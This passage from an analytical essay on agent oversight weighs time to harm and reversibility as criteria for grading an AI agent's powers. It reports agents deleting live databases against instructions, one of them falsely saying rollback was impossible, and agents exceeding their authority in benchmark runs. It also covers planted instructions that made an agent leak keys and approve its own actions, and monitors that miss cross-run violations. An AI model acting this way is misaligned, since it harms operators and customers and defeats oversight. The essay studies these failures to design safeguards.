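None of the five uses time to harm as a criterion. IMDA warns in version 1.5 that agents act too fast for people to catch unauthorised actions before those actions do harm, but it does not list speed as a risk factor. Partnership on AI includes time in its remedy, asking for detection while the agent is working. Bahidika's tier 2 comes closest, since it requires that the user have a "sufficient window to revoke" the action.

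That is an undo window, which can last longer than the time to harm, as it does with the $20 price. Bahidika doesn't say what the window must be sufficient for. The natural answer is for someone to revoke the action before serious harm occurs. With that addition, tier 2 would account for time to harm.

### The shop agent under two schemes

IMDA and Bahidika both give enough examples to place the shop agent's six powers. The IMDA column shows where IMDA recommends a checkpoint, meaning a person has to approve the action.

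| Power | Bahidika | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Tier 1 | No checkpoint, though access to personal data raises the risk |
| Draft replies | Tier 1 | No checkpoint |
| Change prices | Tier 2 or 3 | Checkpoint if a wrong price could make the shop liable |
| Send email | Tier 2 for a templated reply, tier 3 for many other messages | Checkpoint |
| Issue refunds | Tier 3 | Checkpoint, possibly only above a set amount |
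| Delete customer records | Tier 4 if nobody can restore them | Checkpoint |

The schemes disagree most clearly about templated emails. Bahidika would let the agent send them and notify an employee, while IMDA would have an employee approve them first. Since nobody can revoke an email that has arrived, Bahidika's rule works only if the shop delays each message. If the agent sends 400 replies in an eight-hour day, the employee gets a notice every 72 seconds on average, and checking them all takes as much work as approving them all. But if the employee does nothing, the email goes out only under Bahidika's rule. Sending is the better default for a routine delivery update, but waiting is safer for a reply that contains someone's order history.

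They also disagree about deletion, which Bahidika would ban and IMDA would allow with a person's approval. A ban makes sense for a tool that can erase every customer record at once, but a person could approve erasing a single record when the customer has asked for it. The shop should therefore separate bulk deletion from single-record deletion before using either scheme.

Each scheme would keep price changes in the same tier whether the shop has a sales alert or only a daily report, even though a bad change would lose the shop $1,200 with the alert and $20,000 with only the report.

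### How levels and criteria fit together

An autonomy level mostly describes how a person takes part, and the two criteria help determine when that participation is necessary. Suppose one shop's agent needs approval only for deletions, while another's needs it for everything except reading orders. Both agents are at level 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, because the user is an approver in each case. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise the consequential actions that need approval. Time to harm and reversibility, together with severity, are one way to define those actions.

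Time to harm and reversibility can show that a reply to a customer threatening legal action needs a person's attention, but not what that person should do. An approver would accept or reject the agent's draft, while a collaborator would rewrite it. IMDA recommends letting people edit complicated plans before the agent proceeds, and suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. The person's role can affect how many mistakes they catch. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that needs only one careless click to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that does it alone.

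Autonomy levels conflict with the criteria of time to harm and reversibility only if a single level has to cover the whole agent. A certificate that capped the shop's agent at level 3 would require it to consult an employee about routine deliveries, while one that allowed level 5 would let it delete records unsupervised. Reavis asks whether one system could have different levels for different actions. An agent with powers as varied as the shop's should have a separate level for each kind of action.

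### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would remove the top level. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objections that fully autonomous agents could help scientists understand human intelligence or offset human errors. They also discuss the view that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, would be fully autonomous by nature. They answer that people should always keep some control, even over such a system.

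Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The possible exceptions they see are closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and tasks so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors. Shavit and colleagues argue more generally that agents are worthwhile as long as their benefits exceed the cost of running them safely. That would favour judging each use separately over a ban.

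Whether the objection applies to level 5 depends on what counts as "some control". If an off-switch is enough, the objection does not apply, because a level 5 agent still has one. But an off-switch would have been little use to the developer whose agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A better test is whether someone can intervene before serious harm occurs. An agent that could disable its own off-switch would fail this test for everything it did afterwards, so time to harm and reversibility support banning such an agent. Bahidika likewise puts changes to the agent's own oversight settings in tier 4.

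The remaining disagreement is over agents that run unsupervised but can do little damage, such as one that only drafts replies overnight. Time to harm and reversibility give no reason to forbid such an agent. A defender of the ban could answer that these agents rarely stay harmless, because a company that trusts the drafts will soon add a tool for sending them. A firm rule is harder to weaken in this way than a series of separate judgements. The risk is real, but the company can control it by grading the agent again whenever it adds a tool.

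## Can reversibility be judged before the agent acts?

Grading an agent's actions is useful only if the grades are right, so the fourth premise of the tiering argument is that people can judge, before the agent acts, how fast and how reversible the harm would be. Speed is often easier to judge than reversibility. The shop can measure how quickly its coffee machines sell, but whether it could recover a deleted customer record may depend on a backup setting that nobody has checked for a year.

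An operator can label actions by reversibility in three ways. A tool's developer can give it a fixed label, a model can classify each action when the agent proposes it, or software can check the systems that the action would change.

A developer could give the shop's tool for deleting customer records a fixed label of "irreversible". The label takes no effort to apply, and customers can't change it through their messages, but the same label has to cover a test record, a duplicate and the record of a customer of ten years. A model can tell these apart if the conversation contains enough information, though it can also misread the conversation. An environment check would look for the record in last night's backup. This provides the most direct evidence, but someone has to build a check for each tool, and the backup could expire between the check and the deletion.

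### Magentic-UI: always, maybe or never irreversible

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed labels with a model's judgement. The system, a research prototype from Microsoft, browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling down a page never is, so the system does it at once. Clicking a button could open a menu or pay for an order, so it is labelled "maybe", and a language model decides whether to ask the user.

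This model receives the proposed action, the history of the task and four questions. Could the action affect the user's safety or security? Could it be permanent or complicated to undo? Does it affect data, privacy or an important part of the system? Could it affect other people? If any answer is yes, or the model is unsure, the user has to approve the action. Only one of the four questions is about reversibility, so the model is judging whether the action is risky in general. It outputs only yes or no, which doesn't tell the user what the problem is.

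Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None succeeded in the default configuration, but the sandbox provided some of the protection in addition to the labels. When a tester told the agent to read a private access key, it asked for permission, and even with permission it couldn't read the key, which was outside the sandbox. The agent did print the system's environment variables when told to, but nothing leaked because the sandbox contained no sensitive keys.

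With the protections switched off, planted instructions got the agent to send out private keys, and also to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval gate therefore needs to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, even if the labels are good.

The 24 attacks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The tests also covered the whole system, so they don't measure how often the model labels an ordinary action correctly.

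A study with 12 users offers some evidence of false alarms. The participants' tasks included ordering a pizza, and six of them thought the system should not have asked before adding items to the basket, a step that can be undone with one click. Two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Telling a model to ask when unsure makes it safer in theory, but the extra requests can add to approval fatigue. It is also unclear whether people would label actions more consistently, since Bahidika's annotators never rated reversibility.

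### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode now uses all three methods. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without further checks. Anthropic allows the edits because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This assumption fails in a project where nobody has saved a version. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because it could let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

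The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no answer. If the filter blocks an action, the model reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
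|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. If ten in 10,000 tool calls are dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless calls. The full classifier would block about 40 harmless calls and stop about eight of the dangerous ones. Five in six of its blocks would therefore be false alarms, which is tolerable because the agent usually looks for a safer route instead of interrupting the user.

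The 17% comes from so few cases that sampling error alone makes anything from about 9% to 30% plausible. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It has since designed the classifier never to approve data leaks, even with the user's consent, so a user who wants to send secrets elsewhere has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

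The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach it. But evidence about the environment usually appears in tool results, so if the agent has just listed the available backups, the classifier does not receive the list.

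Anthropic has partly filled this gap with environment checks. The classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

Some evidence suggests that this information helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

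Performance can be far worse when the user's instructions are vague. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

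### What labels on a million tool calls can show

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, which relied entirely on a model to label 998,481 tool calls, each in isolation. The model classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as appearing to involve a person in some way.

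Such labels give a rough picture of how people use agents, but the estimated share of a rare category is sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reversible calls and missed 30% of the irreversible ones, the true share of irreversible calls would be about 0.4%. If it flagged no reversible calls but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

A single tool call also contains little information about its surroundings, which more accurate labelling would not change. A request to delete a file does not show whether a copy exists elsewhere. Evidence that a person is involved does not show whether that person checks each refund or only typed the first message. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls, and the three percentages don't show how many of those had a safeguard or a person involved.

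### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent used a single request to Railway's API, the interface for other programs, to delete the volume that held the live database.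 The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the latest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

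The deleted database could be recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

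Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps additional backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. The accounts do not make clear which copy Railway used.

The restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS waited about two days to learn that it was possible. By then, the rental firms had already been harmed on Saturday. The deletion was reversible in that the data could be restored, but the time to intervene was longer than the time to harm.

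### Where the backups were

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. This customer made the mistake personally, so the risk was not specific to agents.

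A label on the command could not have shown whether the volume was live or a test, or whether it had a backup stored elsewhere. The request contained the volume's identification number, which looks much the same in each case. A fixed label of "irreversible" would still have been useful, because it could have made the deletion require approval. But it would have been right only about what the customer could undo, since Railway was able to restore the data.

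If an environment check had tested only whether PocketOS had any backups, it would have passed just before the deletion, even though deleting the volume would also delete the backups that PocketOS could see. A useful check establishes whether a backup would survive the action and whether the operator could restore it before serious harm occurs.

Railway has since made it easier to judge beforehand whether a deletion can be reversed. Deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Railway delays deleting the backups too. It is also reconsidering how customers choose what a token can do. Crane complained that every token had full authority. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. These claims are partly compatible. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live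 database, but Crane wanted tokens limited by type of operation, so that one for managing web addresses could not delete anything.

In a similar, earlier incident in July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes, according to the field guide theorydelta, which cites the AI Incident Database. The user, investor Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that it worked when he tried it. In both incidents, people had reason to think the data was lost when it was not. Before an action, mistaking it for irreversible is less dangerous than mistaking it for reversible, because it leads to more caution, but after the action it can delay recovery.

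### Wrong labels and unenforced labels

A reversibility label can fail because it is wrong or because nothing enforces it, and the PocketOS incident seems to have involved both failures. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That would be a wrong label, although a model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent's instructions also correctly prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but nothing enforced that rule, and the token the agent used still allowed the deletion.

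Research suggests that models can recognise a danger and still go ahead. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, cites work in which agents identified a command as dangerous when asked directly, then carried out risky actions during a task. In other work it cites, models labelled an action as one to block but still preferred to take it. Another benchmark, AgentBoundary, found the opposite error, with models often refusing actions that looked risky but that the user had authorised. These tests concern danger and permission, which overlap with reversibility but are not the same as it.

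The largest of these tests is the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon benchmark, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, started from 44 real cases. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task, and the actions outside the agent's authority. They then created 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

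By design, the test environment did not block the forbidden actions. The agent could always finish the task without them, and it could ask a simulated user for guidance. The 19.2% therefore measures how agents behave when limits are stated but not enforced, not how often they would get past a working approval gate. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on whether the agent had overstepped.

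Agents overstepped at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a gap that could be due to chance. If agents reliably recognised harmful actions and held back, the gap should have been much larger. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so an operator who defends only against attackers would miss much of the problem.

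Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the program, the reasoning effort and the field of use. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are clearer, so this difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping.

More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm. If a user asks only for suggestions and the agent archives emails, the user can undo this in seconds, so a check for irreversible actions would not stop it. Reversibility can help decide how closely to supervise the actions an agent is authorized to take, but it cannot determine which actions those are.

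Since wrong labels and unenforced ones need different remedies, an operator who investigates an incident should find out which it was.

| What failed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | The agent took a live volume for a test volume | Check the target and its backups before acting |
| The label was right but only in the instructions | Cursor's rule against destructive commands | Withhold the credential, or put the rule in the software that runs the action |
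| The label was right but the system wrongly found consent | "Clean up the PR" counted as approval to overwrite history | Require approval that names the action |
| The action took a route without a label | Risky changes that auto mode let through as file edits | Apply the rule to every route to the same effect |

Premise 4 is only partly true. A developer can reliably say in advance that scrolling changes nothing and that an email can't be recalled once it has arrived. For deletions, payments and most changes to a live system, whether the action can be undone depends on the state of other systems when the agent acts, so neither a fixed label nor a model reading the request can determine it.

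The operator can often make reversibility predictable by building a way to undo actions in advance. The shop could set its database to hold every deleted record for 30 days, whichever program requests the deletion, and keep its backups under an account that the agent's key cannot open. It could then rely on that setting instead of predicting the effect of each deletion, and an employee could test it once a month by deleting and restoring a dummy record. For a refund, the software needs to check the payment status at the time, because the shop can cancel the refund only until the payment settles. If the payment company cannot confirm the status, the software should treat the refund as irreversible.

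## When many small reversible actions cause lasting harm

An employee can undo any single deletion if the shop's database keeps every deleted record for 30 days. Premise 5 of the argument for tiers is that people can judge an agent's actions one at a time. But an agent can make mistakes faster than staff can correct them, permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, and many agents built on one model can fail on the same day.

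### 5,000 wrong records in an hour

Suppose the shop lets its agent tidy up customer records, and the agent replaces 5,000 correct addresses with wrong ones in an hour. The database keeps the old values for seven days, so an employee can look up each address and put it back. Staff can correct 50 records an hour. Any one of these changes is minor and easy to reverse, so the shop's tiers would allow it without approval. The time needed to reverse all of them is

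wrong changes per hour × hours until the agent stops ÷ corrections per hour

which is 5,000 × 1 ÷ 50, or 100 hours. In a 40-hour week, staff would correct 2,000 records before the old values expired. They would have to reconstruct the other 3,000 from invoices and emails, if they could. To save every record, someone would have had to stop the agent within 24 minutes.

Whether mistakes can be reversed therefore depends on how many there are, as well as on the cost of undoing each one. In the formula for expected loss, q is the chance that people undo a mistake in time. It is close to 1 for a single wrong address but only 0.4 for each of 5,000 wrong addresses, although each change is the same. A shop that tests its recovery by restoring one dummy record a month measures q only for a single mistake.

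If an AI agent wrongly refunds a $15 delivery charge to 4,000 customers, a shop loses $60,000 even though no refund reaches a $50 approval threshold. Asking one customer to return the money might take ten minutes, but asking all 4,000 would take about 667 hours.

Restoring last night's backup would be faster, but it would also erase legitimate changes. Atlassian, which makes project management software, faced this problem in April 2022 after it mistakenly deleted customers' sites. According to Atlassian, 775 customers lost access on 5 April, and the last regained it on 18 April. None lost more than five minutes of data. *The Story of Atlassians 13 Day Outage* (2023) explains why the recovery took so long. Customers shared databases, so restoring a whole database would have erased the data of unaffected customers. The company's procedure for restoring a single deleted site was not designed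 to restore 883.

The deletion was almost perfectly reversible in terms of data recovered, but some customers went nearly two weeks without their software. Atlassian (2022) later listed remedies including "soft deletes" across all its systems and automatic restoration of many sites at once. The shop could increase its own capacity to reverse changes by logging the old value with every change and writing a program that undoes everything the agent did in a given hour. The program would have to skip any record that someone had edited since. *Can You Undo It?* leaves such checks to the company that deploys the agent, so a "reversible" label doesn't guarantee that they exist.

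### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Reading an order and sending an email are each harmless, but together they can leak a customer's address. An attacker, or an agent with a badly chosen goal, may reach a forbidden result using only permitted steps. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case without an attacker, in which a monitor missed harm done through an authorised action in a competitive setting with several agents.

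*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a series of separately approved actions can still break a rule that covers the whole series. Software can catch some of these violations by keeping a running record. In one test, a user limited how much calendar information an agent could disclose in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was allowed. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task barely helped, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the failures and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

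Other violations are invisible in any single run. Suppose an assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Each offer looks correct even if the private reason influences which free slot the assistant offers. To detect the influence, someone has to compare two runs that differ only in that reason.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm. They also had nine language models judge a two-run example step by step, and eight approved every step every time. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time.

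### Many agents built on one model

A developer may supply the same model to thousands of shops. If the shops' agents made independent mistakes, the average loss per agent would become more predictable as the number of agents grew, just as an insurer that covers many houses can predict its yearly claims. Nagaraj and Lee prove in their second chapter that adding agents doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a shock that hits every agent at once, such as a faulty model update.

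Here is their example converted to dollars. Each agent loses an average of $150 a day through its own mistakes. On 3% of days, a faulty update costs every agent another $1,000. The expected loss is $180 per agent per day (150 + 0.03 × 1,000). Now take the worst 5% of days. Three fifths of them have a faulty update and cost $1,150 per agent, while the rest cost about $150, so the average is $750. In general, with very many agents, the average loss per agent on the worst days is

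ordinary loss + loss from the shock × (chance of a shock ÷ share of days counted as worst)

or 150 + 1,000 × (0.03 ÷ 0.05). The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so a million agents would do no better than a thousand. If the $1,000 loss instead hit each agent independently on 3% of days, about 30 agents in 1,000 would suffer it on a typical day. The average would then stay close to $180 even on bad days.

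The proof assumes that ordinary mistakes are independent, that the shock costs the agents $1,000 each on average, and that shocks are no more common than the days counted as worst. The numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a group of agents may have had only one such shock in its history, or none, so the most important number is the hardest to estimate.

A shop with one agent loses $1,150 on a shock day whether or not other shops use the same model, so the theorem doesn't imply that sharing a model makes each agent more dangerous. The theorem matters most to whoever bears the combined loss, such as an insurer, which would pay $1.15 million for 1,000 agents. It also matters when shops rely on the same payment company to stop mistaken refunds. If thousands of shops ask for help on the same afternoon, many of the refunds will settle before the company can stop them.

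Nagaraj and Lee find that when harm is irreversible, checks made after the action do not reduce the loss, which is similar to their result for a single agent. Removing the dangerous tool or exposing fewer agents to the shock does reduce it. If the developer gives an update to 10% of agents first and finds the fault there, the average loss on the worst days falls from $750 to $210 per agent.

### Would different models help?

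Running agents on different models is another way to expose fewer of them to a shock. This should help with a faulty update, which affects only one developer's customers. It helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the two best models may therefore provide less variety than expected.

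*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are less alarming than they seem, because even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, as both would miss each outcome by the same amount. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models appear depends on what we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. The 33% baseline has a similar weakness, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Both studies also measured answers to questions, which may not predict how often two agents would delete the same file.

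Even completely different models might not be enough if the agents influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model and each lose $150 a day through independent errors. On normal days, each agent's loss also rises by 10% of the others' average loss, because it partly copies what they do. On the 3% of days that are stressful, it rises by 60% of that average. The average loss is then $167 on a normal day and $375 on a stressful one, and the worst 5% of days average $292. No experiment has tested the conjecture that agents copy each other more under stress. In one experiment that Nagaraj and Lee cite, language models followed the crowd less than financial professionals did.

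Using a variety of models also has drawbacks, because the shop would have to test, monitor and update each one, and some would be worse than the best one.

### Limits per hour and in total

The simplest remedy for accumulation is to limit the number of actions. If staff can correct 400 records in an eight-hour day, the shop could let the agent change at most 400 a day without approval. Even if every change were wrong, staff could undo a day's changes in one working day. An hourly limit alone is not enough, because an agent that makes 50 changes an hour around the clock makes 8,400 a week, while staff can correct only 2,000. The drawback of the daily limit is that a legitimate update of 5,000 records would need approval or take nearly two weeks.

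In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes such limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The proposal adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person if its repairs keep failing. In one example, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a program when the fault is in a database. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. The paper reports no measurements of how well the limits work.

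*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on an agent's running totals, though against instructions planted by attackers rather than honest mistakes. The system enforces limits that the user states, such as three emails at most. It also pauses an agent that uses more tool calls than 95% of earlier runs of similar tasks. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the others it fell to 1.4% or less. The agents still completed most of their users' tasks.

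The system also restricts which tools the agent may use and whom it may contact, so these results don't show how much the running totals contributed. The pause is a weak barrier because the system asks the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half each time. After three pauses, the limit is more than three times the original.

### A shared budget for irreversible losses

Limits on each agent can fail to contain the combined losses of many agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then made buying look sensible to all the agents at once. Every order was within its agent's limits, yet the company exceeded its own limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same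 company limit, the factor was 48, in proportion to the number of agents.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a single budget for the whole company. Before each order, a program reserves a cautious estimate of what the company would lose if it had to reverse the order. In the simulation, this estimate is 52% of the order's value. The program refuses any order that would take the total over $250,000. The table compares this with the agents' own limits and with a circuit breaker that stops all purchases once losses reach the limit.

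| Control | Average unrecoverable loss, as a multiple of the company's limit |
|---|---|
| Separate limits for each agent | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses at once | 1.03 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The circuit breaker does badly when information is late, because it reacts only to losses that have already happened. The shared budget never exceeded the limit, but it let through only 14% of the purchases during the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed.

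A budget also depends on accurate estimates. When the program reserved half the correct amount, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the rush made orders harder to reverse, so that the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%, it exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. This is a serious weakness because recovery tends to get harder when many things go wrong at once.

These are simulation results, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also found evidence that agents do act alike. In public test records where agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action.

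The shop could set its budget in minutes of repair work. If correcting a record takes 72 seconds and recovering a refund takes ten minutes, an eight-hour budget would allow 400 record changes, 48 refunds or a mix of the two. Emails would need a separate limit because staff cannot recall them.

### Rules on combinations of permissions

Limits on quantity don't prevent a single harmful combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The rule is meant to last until developers can reliably detect planted instructions.

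The shop's agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies. The shop could have an employee approve every reply, but that would mean 400 approvals a day. It could also split the work between two agents. The first would read the message and pass on only the order number and the type of question, and the second would look up the order and reply. The second agent would never see the customer's words, so it would handle routine delivery questions well but complicated complaints badly. Podala Narasimha recommends a similar separation, again without measurements.

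The rule is designed to limit the damage from planted instructions, so an agent that follows it can still make ordinary mistakes. For example, an agent that can read and change customer records but receives no outside messages has only two of the properties, but it could still corrupt 5,000 addresses in an hour.

### Reviewing whole sequences

Software can also review the steps together. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's complete plan before the first step runs. Each step is labeled as reversible or irreversible, and the system tracks the permissions and costs that build up over a conversation. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead checks while the agent is working. It scores the danger of the next action and the danger that has built up so far, and can pause the agent based on either score.

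Checking the plan before the agent acts is safer, because nothing has happened yet. But an agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the previous one, so the plan may be out of date by the second step. Checking along the way avoids this problem, but it may detect a harmful combination only when one step remains. That is still early enough if the final step does the damage, as when the agent sends an email.

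The best evidence for reviewing sequences is the test by Pandey and colleagues in which adding up disclosures reduced the failures from 22 to zero. The test covered one calendar task, and someone had to set a limit on the total beforehand. Comparing separate runs is harder. None of the six existing safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does it, and a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Withholding the information is more reliable. An assistant that never learns why its user is busy can't let the reason influence its offers, but it also can't use the reason to suggest a better time.

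Premise 5 is therefore false as stated, but the shop can repair it by attaching conditions to each grade. The agent could make up to 400 changes to customer records a day before needing approval. It could send a routine reply without approval if it had access to only one customer's order, but would need approval if it had opened anyone else's. Each grade would then depend on the action, what the agent has already done, and what else it can access.

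## Harms that appear slowly or go unnoticed

Premise 6 of the tiering argument is that harm that comes later leaves more chance to stop it. The shop has five minutes to correct the price of its coffee machine. A mistake that harms nobody for three months is safer than that one only if someone notices it within the three months.

Suppose a larger shop's agent tells 1,000 customers a day to descale their coffee machines with a solution that is slightly too strong. The seals hold for 90 days and then start to leak. Nobody checks the advice, so the first complaint arrives on day 90, when 90,000 customers have already followed it. The table compares this with a solution so strong that it ruins the seals by the next day, and with a shop where an employee checks a few answers against the manufacturer's manual every week.

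| | Leak the next day | Leak after 90 days, no checks | Leak after 90 days, weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after | 1 day | 90 days | 7 days |
| Customers with wrong advice | 1,000 | 90,000 | 7,000 |
| Time left to warn the first of them | None | None | 83 days |

The delay has some value even without checks, because most of the seals are still sound on day 90 and the shop can email a warning. But if only 40% of customers read it in time, about 54,000 machines will leak anyway. In general,

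cases affected = decisions per day × days until someone notices

This formula does not include time to harm. But if the harm is the first sign of the mistake, the number of days until someone notices equals the time to harm, and each day of delay adds 1,000 customers. A long delay with no early sign is then worse than a quick, visible failure. The shop also cannot prevent the first harm, however long the delay, because it learns of the mistake only when that harm appears. An operator should therefore count a long time to harm in an agent's favour only if it has a check that would reveal the mistake sooner. The metal hip implants lacked such a check until registries began to compare patients.

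### Security flaws in code written by agents

Code can work correctly for years and still contain a security flaw, because nothing goes wrong until an attacker finds it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) measured how long defects remain in code written with AI. They collected about 302,600 commits that five coding assistants had made to 6,299 public projects, ran scanning tools on the code before and after each commit, and checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version.

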